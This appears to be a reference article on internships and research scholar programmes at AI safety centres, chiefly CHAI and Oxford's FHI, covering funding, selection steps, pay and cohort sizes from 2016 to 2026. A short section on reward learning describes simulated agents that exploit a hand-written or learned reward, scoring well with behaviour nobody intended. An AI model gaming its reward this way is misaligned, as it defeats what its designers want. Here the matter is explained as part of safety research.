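# Internships and scholar programmes at AI safety research centres in the late 2010s

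## How people entered AI safety research in the late 2010s

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including systems more capable than people. In the late 2010s only a small number of people did this research for a living, and newcomers had few places to apply. Some research centres offered internships of a few months on one project, or two-year salaried posts for people starting a research career. The main hosts between about 2016 and 2021 were the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford; and the safety teams of two AI laboratories, DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco.

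### A small field with few supervisors

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that spending on AI safety was $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and about $6.6 million in 2016. In 2014 nearly all the work took place at FHI and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit near the Berkeley campus. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme, but the largest and best-known technical groups had only about a dozen people in total. At the end of that year MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain had the equivalent of between half a person and one and a half.

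These figures are rough because the DeepMind number rests on anecdotal hiring information and the spending totals assume a cost of $300,000 per industry researcher. Several key people had moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised spending without adding anyone to the field. In an undated career profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin gave a broader headcount of fewer than 100 people worldwide. For comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work.

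MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain were not universities, so they could not award doctorates. Jan Leike, a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, said that many senior machine learning people had left the universities and few professors remained to train students. Competition for PhD places was extreme, he said in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

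He was talking about machine learning as a whole, and students who wanted a supervisor in AI safety had far fewer to choose from. Open Philanthropy, the US grant-maker that funded much of CHAI's and FHI's work, wrote in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) that it considered the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. It had reason to praise Russell because it was funding him, but it was also looking for such people and had money for them. Leike also thought that the field lacked researchers far more than it lacked funds.

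### The four hosts

Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in August 2016. On 29 August, the centre announced that Open Philanthropy had awarded it $5,555,550 over five years (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). His partners included Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, and others at Cornell and Michigan. They studied value alignment, which Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, explained as training AI systems to understand what a person really wants instead of relying only on their initial programming. Russell estimated that, with full funding, the centre could spend $1.5 to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, an assistant director arrived in October 2017 and the first research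 scientist in March 2018, so the interns of summer 2017 joined a centre that probably consisted mostly of professors and their PhD students.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, initially for three years. It brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. By its own account, FHI worked on human extinction, biological risks, forecasting and moral uncertainty as well as AI. Its staff used "macrostrategy" to mean the study of which present actions most affect the long-term future. FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's hiring from 2020. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

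DeepMind, a Google company then best known for the Go-playing program AlphaGo, was still building its technical safety team in 2016. The team was so small when Leike applied that all three of DeepMind's founders interviewed him, which he called atypical. At the time of the 2018 podcast, he still had few colleagues working on safety, and he said hiring more had been difficult. The team collaborated with OpenAI and FHI, where Leike had been a postdoc for about six months.

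OpenAI began in 2015 with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, its safety work picked up pace in 2016. That year, Dario Amodei and his co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed practical research problems for people trained in machine learning. Amodei was working at OpenAI by the time of Leike's interview. The paper mattered to newcomers because it described safety work that an ordinary machine learning student could take up.

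### Reward functions and reward learning

Many intern projects concerned the problem of specifying a reward function, the rule that scores an AI agent's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, training changes the agent to raise its score. In the simplest case, a programmer writes the rule by hand, which is easy for a game that already has points but hard for most other tasks.

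A programmer who wants a small simulated robot to learn a backflip might award points for height and rotation. The robot could then score well by flinging itself about in a way that nobody would call a backflip. Leike worried about the same mistake on a larger scale, where a very powerful system pursues an objective that was easy to write down but is not what its makers care about.

Reward learning means inferring the reward function from human behaviour or judgements. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, Leike and Amodei among them, taught a simulated robot to backflip by this method, and Leike went through the steps in the podcast:

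1. A person watches two short video clips of the robot and marks which looks more like a backflip, or that they look about the same.
2. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these comparisons how the person would rank other behaviour, and turns the prediction into a score.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot to maximise that score. The person keeps judging new clips while this goes on.

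When people stopped giving feedback partway through, the robot kept learning and reached movements unlike any in the predictor's training data. The predictor still scored them with full confidence, often wrongly, and in some cases the robot learned very strange behaviour that happened to score well. In 2018, researchers did not yet know how much feedback such a system needs or how it could detect when to request more.

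CHAI's researchers worked on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants from what they do. This is difficult because people make mistakes. A program that treats every move of a weak chess player as deliberate will conclude that the player wants to lose pieces. Open Philanthropy's grant write-up listed human inconsistency among the topics CHAI might study, along with learning values from text and video.

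### Kinds of placement

An AI safety internship was a paid placement of about three to six months on one project, supervised by a named researcher, called a mentor. At CHAI the mentor was usually a PhD student or postdoc. The intern left with some experience and perhaps a paper, but no qualification.

Some newcomers were employed as salaried scholars. The main example is the Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which FHI described in *Research Scholars Programme* as "somewhere between a research degree, a residency, and a research fellowship". Scholars had two-year contracts and largely chose their own work. In *Senior Research Scholar*, FHI advertised a senior version of the post as a full-time job at £32,236 to £36,609 a year for applicants with at least a master's degree.

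A funded doctorate lasts longer than an internship and ends in a degree, but students must be admitted to the university before they can be funded. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* offered up to eight scholarships to students starting a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, in 2019–20. Holders received full funding, a desk at the institute and the chance to take part in its Research Scholars Programme.

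Research centres hired people for ordinary research jobs based on what they could already do. The Future of Humanity Institute, in *Open Positions at FHI*, invited applications for its research fellowships from people whose existing research would suit the institute. *Open Positions at FHI* also listed shorter visits of three months or more for work on AI alignment, three months for AI governance, and six to eight weeks for a summer fellowship.

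OpenAI (2018) described the position of OpenAI Fellow as a paid six-month apprenticeship in AI research, with no restriction to safety. The title therefore did not necessarily mean that someone was a safety researcher, and it did not mean they were a fellow in the Oxford sense.

### Career advice in 2018

Leike's interview is a good record of what a leading team wanted from applicants at the time. He recommended an undergraduate degree in computer science and mathematics, taking the harder courses where there was a choice. He advised students to try to publish at least one paper before graduating, to prove to PhD admissions that they could do research. They should then, he said, take a PhD in machine learning with a supervisor who had time for them, even if that supervisor wasn't famous. He also suggested going to the main machine learning conferences and reading people's papers beforehand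 to have questions for them.

He said that a PhD was "usually the requirement" for a research post and took five or six years in the United States, or three or four in Europe after a master's. Research engineers, who build and run the experiments, did not strictly need one, he said, and industry laboratories sometimes hired students halfway through. But he thought that people who became independent safety researchers early tended not to do well, and that newcomers often rushed to work on safety before they had the skills.

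This advice was circular, because getting a good PhD place required a paper, writing a first paper generally required an experienced supervisor, and supervisors were scarce. A short placement could help by giving someone without a PhD place a supervised project. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* describes interns who each pursued their own project, with a PhD student mentoring them from the beginning through to publication, and who got a taste of what a PhD would be like. In 2020, the centre's *CHAI Internship Application Is Now Open* still listed a background in mathematics and computer science as a requirement, while research experience in machine learning was a strong advantage but not required.

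An internship also let people find out whether they liked research without committing much time. Leike's test was to work on a project with a university supervisor or in an internship and see how it went. He suggested that someone with a physics PhD read up on machine learning, then do an internship and publish a paper. But he meant machine learning internships in general, and he named MILA, an academic institute in Montreal. A reader who took his warning about hurrying seriously might well have chosen a mainstream internship over one at CHAI.

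For its Research Scholars Programme, FHI wanted people with many ideas who were unsure which to pursue, for instance before committing to a PhD topic. It told those who already knew what they wanted to work on that they might do better to start at once, perhaps with a PhD.

### The programmes by date

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was recruiting interns within months of the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). On 7 November, crmflynn (2016) relayed FHI's call on the forum LessWrong in *FHI is accepting applications for internships in the area of AI Safety*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2017) followed on 11 February with a summer internship offered jointly with CHAI. The earliest dated case at OpenAI is Smitha Milli, then a Berkeley student, who interned there in the summer of 2017, according to CHAI. This does not by itself show that she was on the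 safety team.

The two-year Research Scholars Programme took its first cohort in October 2018. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* reported ten departures in autumn 2020. That year the institute advertised about eight places in a second cohort. CHAI's internship has lasted longest. Effective Altruism's *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities* gives 5 October 2025 as the deadline for the 2026 round.

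Some old web notices have been lost, so any of these programmes may have started earlier or ended later than the table shows. A call for applications shows only that the host was recruiting. The DeepMind row covers ordinary jobs.

| Host and programme | Earliest dated intake | Length | Pay | Latest dated intake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, internship in AI safety | Call of November 2016 | 2.5 months or more | Paid | Starts from September 2018 | crmflynn; Future of Humanity Institute |
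| DeepMind, research jobs on the safety team | Late 2016 | Ordinary employment | Salaried | Hiring in March 2018 | AI Impacts; Wiblin and Harris |
| CHAI, internship (with MIRI in 2017) | Summer 2017 | 12–16 weeks (2026 round) | $5,000 a month in person, $3,500 remote (2026 round) | 2026 round; still running | Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Effective Altruism |
| OpenAI, internship | Summer 2017 | One summer | Unknown | Summer 2017 | Center for Human-Compatible AI |
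| OpenAI, Fellows | Before May 2018 | 6 months | Paid | Autumn 2018 | OpenAI |
| FHI, Research Scholars Programme | October 2018 | 2 years | Salaried | Second cohort, planned for spring 2021 | Future of Humanity Institute; Future of Humanity Institute |
| FHI, DPhil scholarships | 2019–20 | Length of the doctorate | Full funding | 2019–20 | University of Oxford |

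## The CHAI internship in its calls for applications

The public calls for the internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) go back to 2017. They are good evidence of what CHAI offered and whom it hoped to attract, but weaker evidence of who came. CHAI's lists of interns and one participant's notes provide some of that information. The most detailed call, for 2024 internships, closed on 13 November 2023.

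### The first calls, 2017 to 2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and CHAI opened their joint call on 11 February 2017, gave applicants until 1 March and planned to reply by 20 March. Applicants sent a CV, a piece of technical writing of which they were the main author, and a research proposal of one or two pages. The proposal had to suit a particular adviser or research agenda and describe a problem on which the applicant could make progress in one summer. Applicants were not committed to the project they proposed. The organisers wanted to see whether they could make concrete suggestions about a research problem.

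CHAI's three advisers were Andrew Critch, Daniel Filan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and much of what they proposed was theoretical. Hadfield-Menell, for instance, was interested in treating safety problems as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games, in which a machine tries to help a person whose preferences it has to infer. Russell (2022) calls these "assistance games" in *CHAI Progress Report* and presents them as one formal version of the centre's whole approach.

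The organisers expected most successful applicants to hold or be working towards a PhD, either in a closely related area or in another field that they were leaving for AI safety. Undergraduates and master's students would have to be exceptional, with publications or projects as evidence. Advisers would guide the research but would not teach the material. The internship covered basic living expenses for about twelve weeks from early June in the San Francisco Bay Area, and interns received some help with finding housing and with visa documents.

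The interns were more junior than the call suggests. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) named nine interns for 2017 and 2018, and at least three of them had not started a PhD, judging by the biographies in CHAI's *Our People*. Chris Cundy began his PhD at Stanford afterwards, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov was a master's student in Amsterdam, and Steven Wang had been an undergraduate at Berkeley.

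The next call, *Research internship position at CHAI* (DanielFilan, 2018), was posted on LessWrong on 16 January 2018. It contains only a link to the centre's jobs page, and the terms given there have not survived. A moderator moved the post off the front page, where the site did not allow organisational announcements. Nearly two years later martinfukui (2019), CHAI's assistant director, posted *CHAI Internship applications are due by 12/15* on the same forum, two days before the 2020 round closed. He invited any undergraduate or graduate student interested in technical AI safety to apply, and asked readers to pass the notice on because CHAI relied on word of mouth. A centre that recruits this way will hear mostly from people who already know about it and care about the subject, which matters when judging what the internship did for them.

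By November 2020 the Center for Human-Compatible AI had widened its invitation further, giving undergraduates, master's and PhD students, researchers, and professional software or machine learning engineers as examples of suitable applicants. Interns would work on a project with a mentor and join the weekly seminars, social lunches and annual workshop.

### Terms and pay

The call of late 2023 offered internships of 12 to 16 weeks with a flexible start date. CHAI preferred interns to come to Berkeley and paid those who did $5,000 a month, while remote interns received $3,500 a month. It accepted international applicants. As in 2020, applicants needed a background in mathematics and computer science but not research experience.

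CHAI quoted pay by the month and length by the week, so the total depends on how it counted part months. With an average month of about 4.35 weeks, an intern in Berkeley would have earned roughly $13,800 for 12 weeks and $18,400 for 16, and a remote intern about $9,700 and $12,900. If CHAI instead counted the two lengths as three and four full months, the totals would have been $15,000 and $20,000 in person, and $10,500 and $14,000 remotely.

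The call listed no separate allowance for travel or housing, so the extra $1,500 a month for coming to Berkeley had to cover both. An intern with cheap lodging at home might well have ended up with more money by working remotely, but would have missed the daily contact with researchers.

The topics had also changed since 2017. CHAI's researchers still offered projects on reward learning, but they now also offered projects on the adversarial robustness of large language models, meaning their resistance to inputs designed to make them fail, and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. The person who circulated the 2023 call pointed out this range because some of the language on CHAI's website could suggest a narrower programme.

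### From application to offer

The 2023 call set out the selection process with approximate dates:

1. The applicant sends a CV, an academic transcript, and either a cover letter or a research proposal.
2. CHAI reviews the application for motivation, research potential, grades, experience and programming ability, and replies by late November.
3. Applicants who pass this review take an online programming test and get an answer by late December.
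4. From early or mid January, mentors who are interested in a candidate get in touch to arrange an interview. A candidate may speak to more than one.
5. Candidates receive offers by early or mid February and usually start in April or May.

The research proposal, compulsory in 2017, had become optional. CHAI said that most interns had a general interest in AI safety but no project in mind, so it matched them with a mentor who already had a suitable idea. These applicants wrote a cover letter about why they had chosen CHAI, what they wanted from the internship, and which areas of AI interested them. Those with a project in mind could submit a proposal describing it and the kind of mentoring they wanted.

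A successful applicant waited about three months from the deadline to an offer, whereas the 2017 organisers had allowed less than three weeks. This is awkward for students with other offers. CHAI asked them to contact it if they needed a quicker decision. In 2020 it had set an early deadline of 23 November, twenty days before the ordinary one, for people who wanted to hear sooner.

*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes one applicant's experience of the middle of the process two years later. yeedrag spent about an hour on the first form and two on the programming test, and needed no references. The test offered a choice of three problems: Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore promising moves through simulated play; a decision tree, which classifies cases through a series of simple questions; and a variant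 of byte-pair encoding, which breaks text into pieces for a language model by repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair. yeedrag chose the third, which was manageable for anyone who knew the method, and scored 600 out of 600. In mid-December, yeedrag had still not been invited to an interview.

That is one person's experience, but it fits the published steps, in which the test is used to remove applicants and a perfect score guarantees nothing. The test also changed what applicants had to prove. In 2017 they showed their ability through a piece of technical writing and a proposal, which favoured people with research training. A good second-year undergraduate can do well on a coding test. It is a less obvious way to choose someone for a theoretical project, and the 2023 call mentioned no exemption for applicants interested in such projects.

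Applying to CHAI took little time. yeedrag spent three hours on it, compared with 22 on an application to MATS, a larger mentorship programme for AI safety research. The short form and lack of references probably bring in more applications for each place, including some from people who would not have asked two professors for letters. CHAI has not always handled the numbers smoothly. In the 2026 round, according to yeedrag, it mistakenly invited everyone to the second stage, rejected the unsuccessful applicants an hour later, and rejected them again after a week.

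### Matching and capacity

An applicant who passes the test still needs at least one mentor who wants to work with them. If only one mentor makes an offer, the applicant can accept it or decline the internship. If several do, the applicant chooses among them.

Under this rule, the number of places each year depended on how many interns each mentor was willing to take. A strong candidate got no offer if no mentor shared their interests, while a weaker one might get in by fitting a waiting project. A rejection after the interviews was therefore poor evidence of ability. The rule also meant that CHAI could not expand the programme just by raising more money for stipends, since each extra intern needed some hours a week from a researcher who was usually still writing a thesis.

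Far fewer people seem to have volunteered as mentors than the roughly 25 PhD students Russell counted at the centre in April 2022. CHAI published an undated page of mentor profiles, apparently for the 2026 round, which gives the number of mentors as seven but has profiles of ten. Most were PhD students, but they also included postdocs and a senior scientist, Jonathan Stray. Applicants could name their preferred mentors, an option that was not in the 2023 call. With ten mentors, a cohort of twenty would mean two interns each.

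Mentors shared the work unevenly. In the summer of 2020 there were eight mentors for eight interns, but two mentors had two interns each, while another intern had two mentors. The 2021 intake depended much more on one person, the PhD student Adam Gleave. Judging by the interns' biographies and the announcement of their arrival, at least six of the sixteen worked with him. Gleave, the founder of the research organisation FAR AI, finished his doctorate in 2023. A programme that depends this much on one student can lose a large part of its capacity when that student graduates. It can also regain some when former interns return as PhD students and become mentors, as Erik Jenner and Julian Yocum did at CHAI.

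The mentor also determines the subject. Of the ten people profiled, several work on problems close to CHAI's founding purpose, such as getting AI agents to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help. Stray studies how recommender systems affect people and societies, and Sidhika Balachandar works on fairness and healthcare where outcome data are missing or biased. A CHAI internship therefore does not by itself show that someone worked on preventing serious harm from advanced AI.

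### Cohort sizes

CHAI has published the size of its intake only for some years, and it did not count the same way each time. It named nine interns for 2017 and 2018 without separating the two cohorts. It introduced seven of the nine as people its previous interns "include", so there may have been others. A list of names also does not show how many stays each person had. Krasheninnikov's biography, for example, describes a third period at CHAI.

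CHAI's *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020) gives the clearest count, listing eight people, all remote, with a mentor and a project for each. The organisers had expected doctoral students in 2017, but only one of these eight was a PhD student, at Warwick. Three were undergraduates, three were in or about to enter a master's programme, and one was a mathematics graduate who had worked in finance.

In May 2021 CHAI (2021) welcomed sixteen people and called them its largest internship cohort. Thirteen were ordinary interns, two joined as collaborators, and Antoni Lorente was to work with a CHAI researcher through the autumn. The eight of 2020 should therefore be compared with thirteen, or perhaps fourteen, though one figure covers a summer and the other a year. Ten of the thirteen came from universities outside the United States, including three from Cambridge. Mentoring was again remote, so these interns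 did not need a visa or have to move, which may help to explain both the size of the group and where its members came from.

The figure for 2025 comes from a participant, Rachum (2025), who wrote in *Research update* on 1 June, after a month in Berkeley, that he was working alongside 20 other interns, or 21 including him. They sat among CHAI's three rows of desks on one floor of a university building. Each had a research direction, but many had teamed up. His count may have included policy interns or left out remote interns and those who had yet to arrive. The programme had almost certainly grown since 2020, but the increase from 16 to 21 is too small to be strong evidence of this, given how differently the two figures were obtained.

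These counts are incomplete. Shlomi Hod's biography places him at CHAI shortly before he began a PhD in January 2020, so CHAI also had interns in 2019, and others arrived between 2022 and 2024. In September 2026, the *Our People* page had 13 entries under "Interns" and 60 under "Former Interns". Pavel Czempin appeared in both groups, so the page listed 72 people. CHAI had named five other interns in earlier announcements, which brings the total to at least 77.

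The true number is probably much higher. The 13 current entries include several written for 2024, so they cannot cover all 21 people in Rachum's account. The page also uses "intern" loosely, listing the two collaborators of 2021 under "Former Interns" along with Jess Riedel, a physicist who came as a visiting scholar and already had a PhD.

### The policy internship

On 2 April 2024 CHAI (2024) opened applications for a second internship, in AI policy, with a deadline just over two weeks later. Interns would explore how to turn policy goals into technical requirements and technical concerns into policy. The centre had already been moving toward policy work. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) called the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 a turning point and listed meetings with officials in several countries over the following months.

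The internship again lasted 12 to 16 weeks and paid $5,000 a month, but only in person at Berkeley. Applicants had to be enrolled as undergraduate or graduate students in a relevant field, such as computer science, political science or public policy, so the working professionals whom CHAI welcomed for technical projects were not eligible. The selection process was much shorter. CHAI planned to review applications by late April and interview applicants from then until early May, and it listed no programming test.

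A policy intern was to lead a project with a mentor's advice and publish the results as a first-author paper. This wording is firmer than in the 2020 technical call, where CHAI had said only that a project might end in a workshop or conference paper. CHAI's staff page lists one policy intern, Ala'a Tamam, a student of data science and international affairs who had worked in two congressional offices. Another intern, Zeno Marquis, was building an AI policy tracker under the centre's executive director. The number of policy interns CHAI took on is unknown.

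### Who paid, and how many applied

Open Philanthropy provided at least part of the money for stipends. It recommended a grant of $500,000 over two years to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that works with CHAI, to provide the centre's interns with stipends, software and computing power. The grant followed earlier support in February 2022.

At the 2023 rates, $500,000 would pay for about 36 in-person internships of 12 weeks or 27 of 16 weeks, or 14 to 18 a year if none of the money went on software or computing. That is close to the size of the cohorts of the 2020s, so this grant alone could have funded most of the programme for as long as the money lasted. It is less clear who paid the interns before 2022. CHAI could draw on Open Philanthropy's founding grant, and Russell described gifts from organisations and individuals as the centre's main support, but neither fact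 is enough to identify who funded the early stipends.

CHAI does not seem to have published how many people apply. Russell's 2022 report gives numbers for faculty, students and staff but refers only to "many undergraduate researchers and interns". The following year's report counts new postdocs, affiliates and graduate students but gives no figure for interns in its summary of the centre's growth. yeedrag quotes acceptance rates for other programmes, from around 1% to 18% and partly from hearsay, but none for CHAI. Without the number of applicants, nobody can work out how selective the internship was, which makes it harder to tell how much of the interns' later success comes from the programme and how much from selection.

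### The 2026 round and after

The latest confirmed round, for internships in 2026, closed on 5 October 2025. Effective Altruism's listing carries a notice that AI generated the text, so small differences in wording may not be significant. The main terms are easy to compare with those of 2017 and 2023.

| | 2017 round | 2024 round | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 1 March 2017 | 13 November 2023 | 5 October 2025 |
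| Length | About 12 weeks | 12–16 weeks | 12–16 weeks |
| Pay | Basic living expenses | $5,000 a month, or $3,500 remote | $5,000 a month, or $3,500 remote |
| Place | San Francisco Bay Area | Berkeley preferred, remote possible | Berkeley preferred, remote possible |
| Research proposal | Required | Optional | Unknown |
| Programming test | None listed | Yes | Yes |

Through all these changes, the core of the internship has remained one research project of about three months or more, with a named mentor, for people with a technical background. Too little detail survives from the January 2018 and December 2019 calls to show when CHAI introduced monthly pay or the programming test. The monthly rates were the same in the 2023 and 2025 calls, so inflation has reduced their real value.

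The application deadline has moved earlier over time. It was March in 2017, mid-December in 2019 and 2020, mid-November in 2023 and early October in 2025. An undergraduate who wanted to spend the summer of 2026 at CHAI had to apply near the start of the academic year, before most of that year's courses could have introduced them to the subject.

No call for 2027 had appeared by early December 2026. On the previous round's schedule, applications would have closed two months earlier, so CHAI may have skipped a year or ended the programme, but it has announced neither. A November 2025 copy of CHAI's *Work With Us* page lists a postdoctoral fellowship and a form for research collaborators, but no internship. This is almost no evidence about 2027, because the 2026 deadline had already passed and CHAI would have had no reason to advertise the internship.

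## FHI's scholar posts and internships in notices and grant records

The Research Scholars Programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) paid people for two years and largely let them choose their own work, whereas interns at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) had three or four months and one project. FHI also took technical interns, paid for doctorates and, from 2020, ran a summer fellowship. Old web notices list the terms of these posts, and grant records show some of the funding. FHI staff also answered questions about admissions on a public forum, so it is possible to work out how selective two of the programmes were.

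### A two-year post with no set topic

FHI started the programme in 2018 because many applicants for its ordinary research jobs were disappointing. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalled that candidates often seemed too focused on narrow topics and too little interested in connecting their research with other people's. Sandberg was a long-standing member of the institute and warned that his history would be biased and incomplete. His explanation fits the programme, which favoured people with several interests over those with one settled interest.

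Owen Cotton-Barratt directed the programme. FHI could extend a scholar's contract beyond the two years if it had the money. Scholars could sometimes work part-time, but not remotely. They had to live in the UK and, in normal times, come to the office about three days a week. CHAI ran its whole 2020 internship remotely.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) set no research topic. It asked scholars to make "macrostrategy-driven" choices, meaning that they should think first about long-term consequences and pick their projects accordingly. Projects could also involve advising governments, writing software, running workshops or setting up new organisations, and FHI welcomed applicants who planned careers in policy or grant-making. All scholars had to spend some time on research, and FHI told people with no interest in it to look elsewhere.

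FHI had two grades of scholar, which it described as very similar in practice. A Research Scholar typically had, or was about to have, a first degree in a technical subject such as mathematics, biology or economics, and did not need significant research experience. A Senior Research Scholar had a PhD, or a master's degree and some further research. The technical degree was a soft requirement, and historians and social scientists could apply.

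FHI expected to admit both current students and graduates. Scholars could combine the post with their studies only in unusual circumstances, so most students would have had to interrupt their degree. In its general list of openings, FHI described the programme as intended for people who had not yet done a doctorate and for postdocs who wanted to change field. The postdocs had little equivalent at CHAI, where most interns were students.

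### Supervision and reviews

FHI kept most of a scholar's time free and offered an optional framework. Four times a year, scholars could choose a self-contained research project and work on it for six weeks under a supervisor. Someone who joined all four cycles would have spent just under half the year on supervised projects. In the second year, each scholar took on a major project of three to six months, from which FHI wanted a tangible and useful product.

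Scholars each met a personal adviser every fortnight to discuss plans and problems. Every quarter they reviewed the past months' work with an advisory board whose members they had chosen. They also had weekly check-ins, fortnightly seminars on work in progress, occasional retreats and money for research trips. They organised much of the rest themselves, including reading groups and workshops.

FHI thought scholars gained more from its surroundings than from any of this. They shared an office and daily lunches with three neighbouring organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. FHI expected scholars to need less structure over time and was happy for them to spend long periods with collaborators elsewhere or leave early for a better opportunity.

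At CHAI the mentor usually proposed the project and supervised it to the end. FHI scholars had several advisers but chose their own projects, and a scholar who chose badly could lose months before the problem came up at a quarterly review. FHI warned applicants who liked detailed management that the post might not suit them, and several scholars later said they found the lack of structure difficult.

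### How much of the work concerned AI

AI was the most common subject of the scholars' work, judging by what FHI chose to publicise. It listed fifteen research pieces that scholars had written or co-written. Going mainly by their titles, eight are about AI, four about pathogens or disease, and one about both AI and biotechnology. The other two are about moral uncertainty and defences against human extinction.

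Only about half of the eight AI pieces are on technical safety. These include *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, about systems that acquire their own goals in training, and a post on transparency. Three others are on policy or ethics, including a guide to the social impact statements that a large machine learning conference had begun to require. The last extrapolates the performance of future GPT language models.

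Technical AI safety accounts for only about a quarter of the list, so it would be a mistake to count every research scholar as a recruit to that field. The list is a rough guide, however, because FHI chose it partly to illustrate different kinds of success and left out a good deal of work that was not public. Counting papers also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year's research.

The formal job description for senior scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) seems narrower. It said they would develop research questions "within the specific context of existential risk and artificial intelligence strategy". Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The list of publications suggests that FHI did not limit people to these topics.

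Policy work is harder to measure because much of it doesn't lead to publications. Scholars advised the Czech and UK governments on their response to COVID-19 and the Mexican government on its national AI strategy. Some worked on EpidemicForecasting.org, which combined epidemic models with human forecasts. In *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, the programme's project manager, rosehadshar (2020), wrote that most scholars at the time were doing academic work and a few were working on policy.

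Scholars also taught, and FHI named eight courses, summer schools and fellowships that they had run or helped to run. Two were about AI: the Human-aligned AI Summer School of 2019 and a seminar series for a student society in Oxford. Some of the others, such as a summer programme in rationality, may have brought people into AI safety indirectly, but FHI gave no figures for this.

### How FHI chose its scholars

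In 2020, FHI asked applicants for a CV, a covering letter, two referees and a research statement of 1,000 to 1,500 words. In the statement, applicants listed concrete questions they were curious about and projects that might be valuable for the world. They then described two of the projects in more detail, including how they would approach each one and what worried them most about it. FHI did not hold successful applicants to these plans. In an earlier round, it had asked senior applicants for three project ideas in at most 1,200 words.

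The Future of Humanity Institute set the application deadline at noon on 14 September 2020 and planned to notify longlisted applicants that same week. They would have until 28 September to complete a trial task, and FHI would interview shortlisted candidates between 6 and 8 October. In the earlier round, the task had been a short analysis that took two to four hours. The 2020 interviews were due to start just over three weeks after the deadline, whereas CHAI's applicants in 2023 waited about two months before mentors got in touch.

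When asked about avoidable mistakes, rosehadshar said that some otherwise qualified applicants had described the value of their ideas too narrowly, without discussing the long term, while others had seemed overconfident and had not addressed likely obstacles. Both answers suggest that the selectors valued a way of thinking at least as much as technical skill, and so would have chosen rather different people from those selected by CHAI's programming test.

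In August 2020, rosehadshar gave the number of applications and places for each round so far. Max Daniel, a scholar in the first cohort, added the figures for the 2019 summer fellowship.

| Programme and round | Applications | Places taken | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Scholars Programme, first round (started October 2018) | About 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Research Scholars Programme, second round | About 250 | 10 | 4% |
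| Research Scholars Programme, 2020 call | Unknown | About 8 planned | Unknown |
| Summer fellowship, 2019 | About 90 | 11 | 12% |
| Summer fellowship, 2020 | About 300 | 27 | 9% |

Across the first two rounds, 19 of about 400 applicants became research scholars, or just under 5%. Applications rose by about two-thirds between the rounds, while FHI added one place. If the 2020 call had drawn 250 people again, its eight places would have gone to about 3% of applicants.

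Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the numbers for the scholars programme included only people who started. A few others had declined offers, so the acceptance rate was somewhat higher. If four people had declined over the two rounds, for example, the overall rate would have been nearly 6%.

Another reader asked how many scholars had come from "cold" applications, meaning those from people with no previous connection to the selectors. Cotton-Barratt replied, from memory and without checking carefully, that just under half of the scholars had been strangers to everyone on the selection committee, and that about half of the rest had had a single conversation with him. With 19 scholars, this would mean about nine strangers, five people he had spoken to once and five whom the committee knew better.

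These figures show that outsiders could get in, but not whether they had the same chance as acquaintances, because nobody has published how many of the 400 applicants the committee already knew. If the committee knew 40, then ten of those 40 would have succeeded (25%), compared with nine of the 360 strangers (2.5%). Such a gap could come from favouritism or, equally, from good candidates having already sought out FHI's staff.

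Daniel's experience is some evidence that his cohort was not drawn from a closed circle. He had worked for two years at another effective altruism organisation and had attended several of the movement's conferences. Of the eight other people in his cohort, he had briefly met two and heard of two more, and he was surprised that he knew none of the eight even moderately well.

### Two conflicts in the numbers

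FHI's 2020 notice invited applications for a "second cohort" of scholars, but rosehadshar, the project manager, called the same intake the third and was almost certainly right. The admissions figures cover two completed rounds before the 2020 call, and their intakes of nine and ten add up to the 19 scholars given in the post. The job description for senior scholars also gives "Friday 22nd February" as the day FHI expected to notify longlisted applicants. That date fell on a Friday in 2019, so FHI was recruiting between the first intake in October 2018 and the 2020 call.

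It is unclear why the notice used the other number. FHI may have counted the first two intakes as one group, since they overlapped in Oxford for a year or more, or someone may have made a mistake. The group planned for spring 2021 would have been the programme's third.

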